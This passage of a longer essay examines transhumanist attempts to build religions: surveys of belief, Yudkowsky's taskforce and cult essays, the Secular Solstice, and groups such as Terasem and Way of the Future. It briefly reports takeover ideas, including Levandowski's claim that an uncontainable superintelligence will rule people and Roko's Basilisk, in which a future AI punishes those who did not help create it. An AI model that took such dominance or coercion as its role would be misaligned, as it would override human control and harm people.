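Other surveys from the period are easier to examine. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reported on members of the World Transhumanist Association. Smith (2012), a critic of the movement, quoted a reader poll by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes directed. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) described a survey that Terasem paid for. In 2013, IEET surveyed left-leaning transhumanists, whom it calls technoprogressives.

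| Survey | Who answered | How many were not religious |
|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, 2004–05 | More than 1,100 members | 30% atheist and 16% agnostic; 62% secular in all |
| IEET, 2012 | Readers of its website | 60% atheist and 11% agnostic |
| Terasem, July 2012 | 818 volunteers | 81% "not religious" |
| IEET, 2013 | Technoprogressives | 60% atheist or agnostic |

Much of the variation comes from the wording. In the World Transhumanist Association's survey, atheists and agnostics make up 46%, or 62% when combined with secular humanists and followers of other godless philosophies. Terasem's "not religious" could include people who believe in a god but belong to no church. The answers to the 2013 survey add up to 117%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one, and the same person could be counted as both an atheist and a Buddhist.

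None of these was a random sample. Pellissier recruited his respondents in nine days, largely by asking well-connected futurists to tell their followers on social media. About 90% of them were men and 55% were under 30. The editor of one futurist website refused to link to the survey because of concerns about privacy and its methods.

Cannon's *Transhumanism, Atheism, and Misrecognized Religion*, also from 2014, cites a newer IEET poll in which only about half of transhumanists were atheists or agnostics, and reports a fall of about 15% in a decade. But atheists and agnostics already made up only 46% in the 2004–05 survey. The fall appears only if the earlier figure includes the other secular groups, so it may not be real.

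#### A poor market for a new faith

Even the lower figures were discouraging for anyone proposing a transhumanist religion. In the 2012 IEET poll, 1.8% of readers called themselves Cosmists. The published percentages fit a sample of 167 people, which would make three Cosmists. The poll came two years after Goertzel's manifesto, and IEET's readers were among the people most likely to have heard of it.

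A religion without a god might have offended fewer transhumanists. According to Hughes, many members of the World Transhumanist Association felt that nobody could be both a theist and a transhumanist. In the association's survey, 93% expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine help, and 86% based the meaning of life on human responsibility rather than revelation. Huxley could have agreed with both statements. But 24% of the members already called themselves religious or spiritual and may not have needed another faith, and many of the rest did not want one.

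Recruiting in churches also posed a problem, because religious people were used to congregations but liked the transhumanist programme less. Hughes cites a pilot survey by Bainbridge of 430 people, in which about a third of atheists and agnostics approved of copying minds into computers, compared with 10% to 20% of firm believers in God.

Most of the enthusiasts also didn't seem frightened. When Pellissier asked what would happen over the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% of respondents predicted accelerating progress and then the Singularity, while only 3.7% predicted human extinction. A religious movement that hoped to recruit them by warning of disaster would first have had to persuade them that disaster was likely.

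Transhumanists drew opposite conclusions about religion. The philosopher John Messerly, in IEET's *Transhumanism and Religion* (2015), called it "premature transhumanism", a comfort that people needed before they had science and should now give up because it obstructs progress. Cannon answered similar attacks by arguing that religion is the most powerful social technology, for good and for evil, and that people who give it up leave its power to those who will misuse it. He predicted that in a crisis the religious would always out-organise the irreligious.

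### Yudkowsky's early creed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took Cannon's worry seriously but wanted a secular answer. He had once written something like a creed himself, *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), published when he was 20. *The Singularitarian Principles* defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and who works to do so. Singularitarians could not simply wait for the Singularity, which had to be a natural, non-mystical event that benefited the whole world.

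Yudkowsky then wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that a superintelligence would probably be deadly unless its builders first solved very hard problems, and he disowned much of his early work. If his principles had attracted a large and obedient following in 2000, its members would have been working to hasten what he later regarded as the end of the world. Anyone who founds a movement around a poorly understood technology runs this risk, which grows as the movement succeeds.

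### Hymns and the religion-shaped hole

By 2008, Yudkowsky opposed replacing religion at all. In *Is Humanism A Religion-Substitute?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argued that people who try to write a hymn to the nonexistence of God are copying something needlessly, and that the results are always awful. He still valued the feeling of transcendence. A space shuttle launch could bring tears to his eyes, and he thought people would have such feelings even if religion had never existed.

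Several readers disagreed. One argued that evolution had left people with a "religion-shaped hole" that a rocket launch could not fill. He thought a lasting religion needs a powerful god who sees everything, punishes cheats and decides what happens to people after death. He cited the Sadducees, an ancient Jewish sect that denied the afterlife and died out within a few centuries.

Another reader replied that the sect's disappearance did not show what had caused it. The Sadducees were closely tied to the Temple in Jerusalem, which the Romans destroyed in the year 70, and that would explain their end at least as well. The same reader suggested that people may need only meaning, and that religions have become good at providing it. If so, something else might provide it too. The disagreement matters for the science-based religions because most of them leave out the watchful, punishing god that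 the first reader thought essential.

### From churches to taskforces

Yudkowsky admitted that religious people were better at getting things done together. In *Can Humanism Match Religion's Output?* (2009), he argued that someone trying to bring food and shelter to tidal wave victims would do far better to ask the Pope to mobilise Catholics than to ask Richard Dawkins, the biologist and campaigner against religion, to mobilise atheists. He thought that as long as this was true, any growth in atheism at the Church's expense would be a hollow victory.

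He had encountered the problem while fundraising. In another essay that month, he described an online appeal he had run for a non-profit, aimed mainly at atheists and programmers. People who declined to give explained their reasons at length in public, while most donors kept quiet, so anyone following the discussion would have thought that hardly anybody supported the cause. At his childhood synagogue, by contrast, members announced their pledges in front of one another.

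Yudkowsky suspected that religion's advantage came mainly from believers regularly meeting other people who shared their cause. The more obvious explanation is that believers fear hell and hope for heaven, which would mean a secular group could never catch up. He doubted this because people who believe in hell still sin, much as smokers who fear cancer still smoke.

He offered no data, but the next year the political scientists Robert Putnam and David Campbell reported in *American Grace* that Americans who often went to church gave and volunteered more than others, even for secular causes. Having close friends in the congregation predicted this generosity, but particular religious beliefs did not. The finding supports Yudkowsky's guess, although generous people may also be better at making friends.

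#### How a taskforce would work

In *Church vs. Taskforce*, Yudkowsky proposed building communities around shared work instead of worship. People in a city would form a group around the most specific task that could attract enough of them. Someone who couldn't find 50 fellow Linux programmers might settle for 15 people who wrote open-source software of any kind. By working together on something that needed doing anyway, members would get the friendship and practical help that churches provide.

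Yudkowsky thought a group designed to provide community could improve on churches, which do so almost by accident. It could share a plain building with other groups instead of paying for stained glass. It could also seek out people who had just moved house, since they need friends most. Bainbridge had noticed that successful new religions recruit the same people. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not understand church communities well, and that the first benefits he could think of were "brownies and babysitting".

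He also proposed that members give at least 5% of their income to effective causes, half the traditional tithe. He thought that if they made even half as much effort as the average Catholic, they could achieve twice as much by making better choices. Each hour or dollar would then have to do four times as much good. This is plausible where charities differ greatly in effectiveness, as they do in global health. It is harder to judge for extinction risks, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a project prevented.

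Even a group organized around shared work needs some shared belief, since people will join a group to prevent an AI catastrophe only if they already think one is possible. But a taskforce has an advantage over a creed in that its members can see whether the work is getting done. A Linux group, for example, will notice if its software crashes. A group working against a danger decades away gets much weaker feedback, and its members may come to judge one another by loyalty rather than results.

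### How causes turn into cults

In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky warned that every group with an unusual goal would drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members constantly resisted it. People naturally favour insiders, admire leaders too much and stop criticising ideas they love. He thought that neither having a good cause nor calling the group "rational" would protect members from these habits.

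He therefore advised people to ask how much cultishness a group has and where, instead of whether it is a cult. He gave the example of science, where reviewers may trust a paper too easily if they can see that a famous professor wrote it, so some journals hide the authors' names. In a companion essay on Read the Sequences, a site that republishes his work, he criticised people who look for reassurance instead. They read that cults deprive members of sleep, notice that their own group lets them sleep, and stop worrying.

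This warning is in some tension with the taskforce. Regular meetings, strong feelings about a cause and pressure to give money increase a group's output and also make it harder to disagree or leave. Yudkowsky knew that the drift takes effort to resist, but his taskforce essay did not say who in the group would be responsible for resisting it.

The people who gathered around his writings, usually called rationalists, have since tested the warning. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* examines the harmful groups that formed among them, including the violent Zizians, the best known. Several people interviewed for the article said his essays provided the raw material for a cult. The article also defends Yudkowsky, who stayed out of community-building and surrounded himself with people who disagreed with him. It adds that many newcomers were looking for an authority they could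 trust. A founder therefore cannot prevent cults just by refusing to be a guru, because disappointed followers can find another leader.

### The Secular Solstice

Some of Yudkowsky's readers wanted to sing together anyway. In December 2011 Raymond Arnold, a member of the New York group for readers of Yudkowsky's forum Less Wrong, organised an evening of songs and readings for the winter solstice. It drew partly on the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, whose stories depict a universe indifferent to people. Arnold developed it into a public event, the Secular Solstice, and groups in other cities started holding their own. The largest, in the San Francisco Bay Area, attracts several hundred people.

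The evening usually goes from light to darkness and back. It opens with cheerful songs in a bright room. The organisers then dim the lights or put out candles one by one, while the songs and speeches turn to winter, disease and death. At the darkest point, someone may speak by one candle, or everyone may sit in silence. The lights then return, with songs about what people have achieved and might still do. One of the best known of these is Arnold's "Brighter Than Today", which begins with early humans discovering fire.

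The dark part often deals with extinction. Organisers have used Yudkowsky's essay *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), which argues that nothing in the laws of nature will save humanity from a fatal mistake. Participants hear that survival depends on what people do, and that people may fail. In Stark and Bainbridge's terms, this part of the ceremony offers no compensator. It lets people think about a frightening possibility together, and some later songs offer hope without a guarantee.

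Participants often praise the chance to face such fears with friends. On Less Wrong, others objected from the beginning that ritual makes ideas feel true without giving any reason to believe them. Arnold acknowledged this danger and argued that people should build rituals only around beliefs they have already examined carefully. People have also complained about unfamiliar songs that are hard to sing and small children who make noise during the silence. The growing fear of AI has made the dark part harder to get right, because some participants expect a catastrophe within their lifetimes and may go home more frightened than inspired.

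The Solstice shows that a group of mostly secular people can keep a ritual going for well over a decade. It does not quite refute Yudkowsky's view of atheist hymns, because he had also said that a good one is a song about something worth singing about, and a song about fire meets that test. It is unclear whether the ritual makes attendees work harder, because the people who write about it are mainly those who keep coming, and many of them already worked on the risks it describes.

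A yearly event also takes much less commitment than a weekly one. The sociologist Jacqui Frost spent three years studying the Sunday Assembly, a network of congregations for the non-religious. In *Atheist Churches and AI Utopias*, Frost found that the congregations borrowed openly from religious services. *The Atlantic* reported in 2019 that the network's monthly attendance had fallen from about 5,000 in 2016 to about 3,500 in 2018.

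### Have taskforces matched the churches?

Secular groups have done best at recruiting small numbers of very committed people. Giving What We Can, a British charity founded in 2009, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, twice the share Yudkowsky suggested. About 10,000 people had taken the pledge by 2025. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints also asks for 10%, and it has more than 17 million members. Many members don't pay it in full, but if even one in a hundred did, they would outnumber the pledgers by about 17 to 1.

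Religious organisations also receive far more money. Americans gave them roughly $146 billion in 2024, according to the annual *Giving USA* report. Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder of work on AI risk, gave about $4 billion across all its causes in roughly its first decade. Most of that came from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so it is weak evidence of how well secular groups can persuade ordinary people to give.

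But churches spend much of their money on buildings and clergy and very little on extinction risks, which the taskforces do far more to address. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical jobs. There were only a handful when Yudkowsky wrote his essays. Many entered the field through the kind of community he described, with local groups, shared houses and shared work. But most of them also earn salaries, so friendship and conviction cannot fully explain the growth.

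This growth counts against the claim that only a religion could motivate people to work on such dangers. It does less to answer Yudkowsky's challenge, which was about mobilising large numbers of ordinary people. A retired bus driver can sing in a church choir, cook for a funeral and bring his neighbours along. A taskforce of AI researchers has much less for him to do, though a law to slow the technology down might need millions of voters like him.

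## What became of the churches and movements founded

While transhumanists argued about whether to imitate religion, some of them founded churches. The table covers the best-known attempts since 2000 to build a religion, or something close to one, around future technology.

| Group | Founded | Doctrine | Members and money | Stance on AI risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terasem | 2002 | Death is optional, and people are building God | No member count; its foundation had $4.9 million in 2024 | Develop technology ethically and expect a kind result | Active |
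| Society for Universal Immortalism | Early 2000s | Science should eventually raise everyone who has ever lived | No published figures | Hopes a superintelligence will help raise the dead | President died in April 2026 |
| Mormon Transhumanist Association | 2006 | Technology is one of the means by which people become like God | 1,268 members; $308,445 in assets | Teach AI to be good instead of only controlling it | Active |
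| Turing Church | 2010 | Future science may resurrect the dead | Online circle; no member count | Its founder wants faster AI development | Active online |
| Church of Perpetual Life | 2013 | The Creator wants people to live indefinitely | No published figures | Concentrates on ageing | Still held services in the 2020s |
| Way of the Future | 2015 | AI will be a god | Founder claimed "a couple thousand people" in 2023; gave away $175,172 | Win the machine's goodwill before it takes over | Dissolved in 2020; relaunch announced in 2023 |
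| Theta Noir | 2020 | A future AI called MENA will end inequality | No published figures | Expects a benevolent ruler | Active as performance art |
| Don't Die | Announced as a religion in 2025 | Staying alive comes before everything else | No published roll of members | Align AI with human survival | Active |

Even if every group published a membership count, adding the counts together would overstate the total, because some people belong to several groups. Mike Perry, for example, belonged to the first three groups in the table, the Church of Perpetual Life and two others (Cannon, 2026, *In Memory of Mike Perry*). Perry, a computer scientist, looked after frozen bodies at Alcor, a cryonics organisation, for nearly four decades, and his colleagues froze his body when he died in April 2026.

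Perry was president of the Society for Universal Immortalism, which Croft (2023) says was first called the Transhumanist Church. Its doctrine is close to Fedorov's. In *Christian Atheist Universal Immortalism*, Perry rejected the supernatural but took Jesus's command to raise the dead as a practical instruction. He wanted to save every sentient being, including the fleas on cats and dogs. He also made resurrection easier by lowering the standard for success when records are lost. If nothing in the present shows whether a dead man ate eggs or toast one morning, Perry thought both pasts were equally real, so scientists could revive the man with a memory of either breakfast and he would still be authentic.

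The Church of Perpetual Life, in Florida, was more like an ordinary church. Motherboard's *The Transhumanist Church That Has Faith in Technology* describes a church that holds a monthly service with guest speakers on longevity, uses a fiery phoenix as its symbol and considers Fedorov its prophet.

Theta Noir began as a plan for an album. Its artists added videos, poetry and live rituals, and in 2023 they released an online game with coded messages. The anthropologist Beth Singler classes it as a new religious movement, while the group calls its work performance art that creates "speculative counter-myths". People can enjoy the rituals without believing that MENA will ever exist, so a large audience would not show that a faith had grown.

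Don't Die is partly a religious answer to AI. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who spends heavily on slowing his own ageing, used the slogan for a health programme and public events before announcing in March 2025 that it was becoming a religion. He tells followers not to die, not to kill one another, not to destroy the planet, and to align AI with those aims. Most of what followers do, however, concerns diet, sleep and medical tests. Johnson told *Wired* in 2025 that he might sell or close his supplements company because it made people doubt the philosophy.

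### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, who helped start Google's self-driving car project, addressed superintelligence more directly than the other founders. In the articles of incorporation he filed in 2015, quoted by the University of Chicago Divinity School, he said his church would "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead" based on AI and improve society by worshipping it.

Levandowski explained his reasoning to *Wired* in 2017. He argued that people run the planet because they are smarter than other animals, so a machine much smarter than people will end up in charge. He thought nobody could keep such a machine locked up and that trying would only make it resentful. He said people should instead raise it like a gifted child and make sure it knew who had helped it. The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously* reported that he hoped it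 would see humans as "beloved elders". He also suggested it might treat people as pets or livestock, depending on how they behaved.

Worshipping a machine for protection works only if the machine cares who helped it. Humans often feel grateful, but a machine would not necessarily do so unless its builders knew how to give it that feeling. Worship would protect no one if they lacked that knowledge, and it would add nothing if they had it, because they could then make the machine care about humans directly.

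The church existed mostly on paper. According to The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, tax records show no activities, assets, income or spending from its opening in 2015 until 2017. Google sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, and accused him of taking 14,000 confidential files. In May 2017 Uber threatened to dismiss him unless he cooperated in the case. The next day he drafted bylaws that kept him in charge of the church until he resigned or died.

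Later that year Levandowski promised a gospel called "The Manual", public worship and probably a building, according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church*. Futurism's *True Believer* says the church never had a location, rituals or gatherings. The timing made some journalists wonder whether the church was a scheme connected with his legal troubles. He had filed the first papers well before Google sued, so the lawsuit doesn't explain why he founded the church, though it may explain why he began to publicise it.

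Levandowski dissolved the church at the end of 2020, and the news came out the following February, as Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reported. He gave the church's balance of $175,172 to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and said the protests over George Floyd's murder had inspired him. The balance had not changed since 2017, so the church had apparently neither raised nor spent anything.

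In November 2023 Levandowski announced on a Bloomberg podcast that the church was back and that "a couple thousand people" were already seeking a spiritual connection with AI through it, Business Insider reported. He now also wanted the church to give people in rural America a say in how companies build the technology. This is a better plan than seeking the machine's favour, because public pressure can change what developers do. But when a reporter for The Revealer looked for the congregation in 2024, he found only a Reddit group with 342 members. He could not establish whether Levandowski had approved the group, and its moderator refused an interview.

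### Terasem

Terasem has a fuller doctrine and a small but real religious life. Its founders, Bina and Martine Rothblatt, took the idea from Earthseed, a fictional religion in Octavia Butler's novels. Terasem Journals' *About Terasem* lists its four Truths, and the founders' son, Gabriel Rothblatt, explained them to the Mormon Transhumanist Association in *Terasem Movement Transreligion* (Rothblatt, 2013).

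1. Life is purposeful. Its purpose is to create diversity, unity and joyful immortality.
2. Death is optional. Nobody dies as long as enough information about them survives.
3. God is technological. People are making God by building technology that is ever more knowing, powerful, widespread and kind.
4. Love is essential. It must connect everyone before God is complete.

Members practise three kinds of ritual. Uploading means recording one's life and retelling shared stories. Networking means meeting other people and spreading the message. Meditation includes prayer and kundalini yoga. Rothblatt told a Mormon audience that Wilford Woodruff, a president of their church, had already practised uploading by keeping a journal for 63 years.

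Terasem's followers hope to live again through "mindfiles", the records they build up of their thoughts, memories and feelings. Rothblatt said that a person whose body has died but whose information survives is in "cybernetic biostasis". Future software called mindware would bring the person back, if the person wanted that. LifeNaut, one of the movement's projects, stores mindfiles for free. Another project produced BINA48, a talking robot head based on about 100 hours of Bina Rothblatt's speech and memories.

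The weak point is that the Truths do not define "enough", so a member cannot find out whether she has saved enough. A few thousand photographs and messages might suffice, in which case most people with a phone already have what revival requires, or revival might need the brain's detailed wiring, which no mindfile comes close to recording. Even an excellent file would face the objection to Bainbridge's recordings, that the revived person might be only a copy.

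Terasem also hopes to help people who left no files. Turing Church's *Terasem* quotes a passage from the movement's scripture about ancestors' souls returning to life when people emulate the ancestors' lives and surroundings. It also quotes Martine Rothblatt's 2009 call to become "religiously fanatic about galactic colonization". According to Prisco, she thought cautious approaches might be too restrictive for that goal.

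The doctrine gives followers a strong reason to prevent extinction, because people must survive to open the files. But the third Truth assumes that technology will become kinder as it becomes more powerful, which people who fear superintelligence doubt. Terasem calls for "geoethical" development, meaning safe for people and the environment, but does not say when its followers should stop building.

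Prisco joins other Terasem members for an online gathering on the tenth of every month and helps organise two online conferences a year. Goertzel, Max More and Bainbridge have spoken at these conferences. Prisco calls Terasem "small but growing" but gives no number. Members would be hard to count because, according to Gabriel Rothblatt, anyone who works for Terasem's goals belongs to it without joining.

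ProPublica's *Terasem Movement* shows that one of Terasem's three organisations had $3.7 million at the end of 2020 and nothing a year later. Over the same year, the net assets of its sister foundation rose from $1.4 million to $5.8 million, according to ProPublica's *Terasem Movement Foundation Inc*. The foundation's own surplus explains only about $660,000 of that rise. The rest nearly matches what the other organisation had held, so the founders probably merged the two funds.

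In 2024 the foundation received $142,246 in contributions and spent $451,908. In several earlier years it had received no contributions. It had one paid officer in 2024, and three of its seven directors were Rothblatts. On these figures it looks more like a family endowment than a self-supporting congregation, though they would not include members' gifts to Terasem's separate religious organisation. At the 2024 rate of loss, the foundation's money would last about 18 years.

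### Fieldwork among people who hope to live forever

The anthropologist Abou Farman spent years with American immortalists for *On Not Dying* (2020). He attended their meetings, visited their organisations and interviewed people who had arranged to have their bodies frozen or who expected the Singularity. He argued that their hopes grew out of secular life. In his account, secular people learn that they have no soul and that the universe has no purpose, but they also learn to value each individual and to expect science to keep solving problems. Some therefore come to see death as an unsolved problem.

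Farman also found that they wanted more than a longer life. In an earlier article, *Re-enchantment Cosmologies* (2012), he described people who believed that intelligence would spread through the universe and give it a purpose. This belief put humans in an awkward position, because they would create the minds that made them obsolete. Someone who signed up for cryonics to see her family again probably won't accept that outcome, though someone who identifies with intelligence in general may.

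Jon Bialecki studied the Mormon Transhumanist Association for *Machines for Making Gods* (2022) by attending its conferences, interviewing members and following their discussions online. He found Mormons and former Mormons who read their church's promises as descriptions of what engineers might do.

Mormon transhumanists' plans for raising the dead resemble an existing Latter-day Saint practice. Church members search old records for the names of their ancestors, and living members receive baptism on behalf of those ancestors. The transhumanists imagine much more powerful computers doing a similar search to recover whole people. Bialecki concluded that this religious background matters, and that critics are too quick to treat secular transhumanism as religion in disguise. His finding suggests that a founder who keeps the technological hopes but drops the old religion may also lose the habits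 that made those hopes feel natural.

Bialecki's subjects spent much of their discussions on resurrection and the creation of new worlds. The association considers extinction through the New God Argument, which starts from trust that humanity will survive. Fieldwork can show how members reason, but not how many of them fear AI.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association has since taken up AI safety. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* compares the problem to a story in Mormon scripture about a council in heaven before the creation of the Earth. The council weighed a plan to force people to be good against one to let them choose, knowing that some would fail. The association prefers the second approach for AI and calls it closer to education than to engineering. It also argues that theologians have useful experience because they have spent millennia thinking about what a far more intelligent being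 would want.

The comparison leaves out a large difference in power. In the Mormon story, the spirit who proposed the rejected plan rebelled, and God cast him out. God could safely let his children choose badly because they could not overthrow him, whereas humans might be unable to remove a superintelligence that turned out badly.

Not every speaker at the Mormon Transhumanist Association's events is so hopeful. According to the association's *artificial intelligence* page, Evan Hadfield argued at its 2024 conference that advanced AI seriously threatens human flourishing, because people may lose control of it or power may fall into too few hands. He also proposed practical steps against these dangers. So a group like this can at least give its members a place to discuss the risk.

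### How fast did they grow?

The Mormon Transhumanist Association is the only group in the table with membership figures over many years. It reported 120 members at the end of 2010 (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011) and growth from 143 to 255 during 2012 (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2013). Cannon (2014) gave a figure of 413 for April 2014, and the association's current *About Us* page lists 1,268.

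In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), Rodney Stark estimated that Christianity grew by about 40% per decade during its first three centuries, and noted that the Mormon church had averaged 43% per decade over the previous century. The association has grown faster than either, by roughly 150% per decade since 2014.

The percentage makes the association's growth look more impressive than it is, however, because a small group can double by adding only a few people. The association gained 133 members in 2013 but has averaged only about 70 a year since April 2014. The Latter-day Saints started with six members in 1830 and had about 52,000 twenty years later, roughly 40 times as many as the association had at the same age. Their converts also took on far more demanding duties, and many moved across a continent.

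Even a very successful religion would grow slowly by the standards of AI. At Stark's rate for early Christianity, the association would need 20 decades to pass a million members:

1,268 × 1.4²⁰ ≈ 1.06 million

Even at its own faster rate, it would need more than 70 years. Bainbridge thought humanity had only a few decades to act, and many AI researchers expect superintelligence sooner than that. A new religion founded today would therefore have to grow faster than any religion on record to protect humanity by its numbers alone.

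### Why they stayed small

The lack of families and congregations is probably the most important reason. Stark and Bainbridge reported in *Networks of Faith* (1980) that about one in a thousand approaches led to a conversion when Mormon missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, compared with about half when a Mormon friend or relative invited the person home to meet the missionaries. Followers of a religion that meets mainly on Zoom have few chances to make such invitations.

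Children explain less of the difference than one might expect. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) recorded 385,490 converts in 2025 and only 91,835 new children. It had 32,046 congregations and more than 78,000 full-time teaching missionaries, and gained about five converts per missionary. It baptises about as many people in 29 hours as the transhumanist association has members. Yet LDS Church Growth (2026) reports that the church's American membership fell by 186 that year, despite a 17% rise in baptisms there. Even an experienced church with many missionaries struggles to grow in the United States, where most technological religions recruit.

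Many potential recruits also dislike religion. The surveys of transhumanists and the association's relative success both support this explanation. The association drew on people who were already religious, so it did not need to persuade atheists to join a church. In its 2010 survey, 77% of its members were Latter-day Saints and 77% believed in God. But this strategy limits growth, because few people are both Mormon and transhumanist, and members who already have a congregation do not need another.

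The lack of a date for the promised immortality seems a weaker explanation, because Christianity grew for centuries although its followers did not know when Jesus would return. A reward that may come in 30 years or 3,000 gives people little reason to attend weekly services, but an open date also protects a movement from failed predictions. The bigger handicap may be that people can check progress toward a technological promise. Christians do not expect scientists to report progress toward heaven, whereas a cryonicist can see each year that nobody has revived a frozen person.

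Some groups also ask very little of their members. Siviq's *Mormon Transhumanist Association* shows that the association received $32,069 in contributions in 2025, about $25 per member, and held 90% of its assets in the cryptocurrency Ether. The economist Laurence Iannaccone has argued that demanding churches often do well because they drive away people who want the benefits without contributing, which leaves a more committed group. By that reasoning, Terasem's rule that nobody has to join weakens the group, even though it makes it more welcoming.

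Dependence on a founder is less of a problem than it seemed. Way of the Future has done almost nothing without Levandowski, and Terasem still relies heavily on the Rothblatts. But *Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association* (Cannon, 2017) reports that the association changed its leadership in 2016. The association kept growing, and its present leader, Carl Youngblood, works full-time without pay.

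### Small groups with well-placed members

A small movement can matter, as the early rocket societies did. Youngblood (2025), in *MTA Year-End Report*, describes an invitation to speak about intelligence and scripture at the Latter-day Saints' headquarters, at a conference that one of the church's apostles also addressed. If the association's 1,268 members persuaded the church to take a position on AI, they could affect what nearly 18 million people hear on a Sunday. So far, the church has no official position on transhumanism.

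Martine Rothblatt, who founded Terasem, could do more on her own than most congregations. She founded a satellite radio company and then United Therapeutics, a drug company that develops pig organs for transplant into people. Her beliefs may well affect how she spends her money and time. But she started United Therapeutics several years before Terasem, because her daughter had a deadly lung disease, so the company is not evidence of what the religion achieved.

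Vitalism, a newer movement against ageing, has had a clearer influence. Its founders, Nathan Cheng and Adam Gries, and their allies have been helping to shape American state laws that give patients easier access to unproven treatments. A few committed people can evidently affect legislation when they have a specific request and lawmakers face little opposition. But these laws loosen control over a risky technology, and a movement to restrain AI would face companies with far more money than the opponents of experimental medicine have.

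## Whether belief in superintelligence is itself a religion

The new churches stayed small, but many people who never joined one also expect superintelligence, and some of them run the companies trying to build it. Several scholars and critics think these people already share a religion. If so, a version of the science-based religion that Bainbridge wanted already exists. Its believers include people who control billions of dollars, so its effect on their decisions would matter a great deal.

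### Ancient apocalypses and robotics books

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the best-known comparison in a 2008 article and a book, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular works by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world, expected God to replace it, and hoped for purified bodies in the new one. Kurzweil and Moravec were unhappy with bodies that age and die, expected machines to end that condition, and hoped to live on as minds with virtual bodies. Tirosh-Samuelson, who draws on Geraci's work, notes a large difference. In the ancient texts God defeats evil, whereas in the modern books evolution takes God's place.

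Moravec even described a kind of last judgement. He wrote that intelligent machines would outgrow the Earth, and that anyone who failed to keep up would probably be eaten for their materials. Unlike the ancient last judgement, his would select people by their ability to keep up rather than by their righteousness.

Geraci also compared American roboticists with Japanese ones. Shinto priests consecrated robots in the early years of Japan's robotics industry, and Japanese engineers liked to build humanoid robots, while the Americans tended to avoid them. He connected this difference with Buddhism and Shinto, which don't divide mind from body as sharply as Western religions do. The comparison is better evidence of religious influence than a likeness between texts, because both countries had much the same technology. But the countries also differed in many other ways, so religion may not be the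 whole explanation.

The comparison of texts is weak evidence of what most AI researchers believe, because Kurzweil and Moravec wrote for a wide audience and were unusually bold. A work's themes also may not reflect its makers' beliefs. Geraci himself found many transhumanist themes in video games, yet nearly all the designers doubted that transhumanist predictions would come true.

The apocalyptic pattern also fits real dangers. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* lists stages that religious and technological stories share, including a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a new era. One of its secular examples is a story in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, their warning would fit the same pattern, so fitting the pattern doesn't show whether a warning is true.

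### A secular faith

Tirosh-Samuelson traced transhumanism back to Huxley and two of his friends, the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, whose trust in science she likened to religious devotion. She also found that the movement shares features scholars find in world religions, such as leaders, authoritative books, moral values and a promised future without death. She therefore concluded that it "functions as a religion, albeit a secularized one".

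She acknowledged that the answer depends on how one defines religion. She saw transhumanists who want healthier and cleverer people now as plainly secular, and only those who hope to live forever in computers as apocalyptic. Even so, she applied the label to the movement as a whole. The philosopher Boris Rähme rejected it and called transhumanism a secular ideology, because most transhumanists don't believe in anything supernatural.

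In 2012 she predicted that transhumanism would eventually develop its own rituals. Terasem already had some, and the Secular Solstice has since spread to several cities. But most people who expect superintelligence take part in neither, which suggests that the belief can thrive without the weekly habits that hold a congregation together.

### Roko's Basilisk

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied what people wrote online when they were frightened by Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on Less Wrong in 2010. It supposes that a future superintelligence, wanting people to build it as early as possible, will punish everyone who knew it might exist and did not help, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. Hearing the idea therefore seems to give people a reason to obey a machine that does not exist yet.

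In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler compared this with older religious arguments. The title refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should bet on God's existence because they could gain an eternity of happiness. Using sources that included forum posts, Reddit threads and wiki pages, she found that the idea had caused uproar and anxiety among people who prided themselves on being rational and mocked religion. She called their expectations implicit religion, a term close in meaning to quasi-religion.

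The Basilisk also shares a weakness with Pascal's bet. Pascal's critics pointed out that a different god might punish the people who bet on his. Similarly, a different superintelligence might punish the people who helped build the first one, so it is unclear how anyone should act on the threat.

Singler's material can't show how many people took the threat seriously, because people who found the idea silly had little reason to keep writing about it, and at least two of the threads she cited were attempts to defeat the argument. One frightening post also reflects only a small part of what people believe about superintelligence.

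In a 2020 article, Singler examined tweets by people who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm" when their posts spread widely or an app offered them good work. Singler read such posts as signs that people think about AI in religious terms. Many of the writers were probably joking, much as atheists say "thank God". They were also thanking existing software that ranks posts and hands out jobs, so the phrase is poor evidence about belief in superintelligence. It does suggest that people readily use religious language when their luck depends on a system they can't see into.

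### Gratitude to the machines

Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, thought earlier scholars had paid too much attention to doctrines and too little to what transhumanists feel. They borrowed a test from the American psychologist William James, who in 1902 described four marks of mystical experience. The person can't put the experience into words, feels that it has revealed a truth, finds that it soon passes, and feels in the grip of a higher power.

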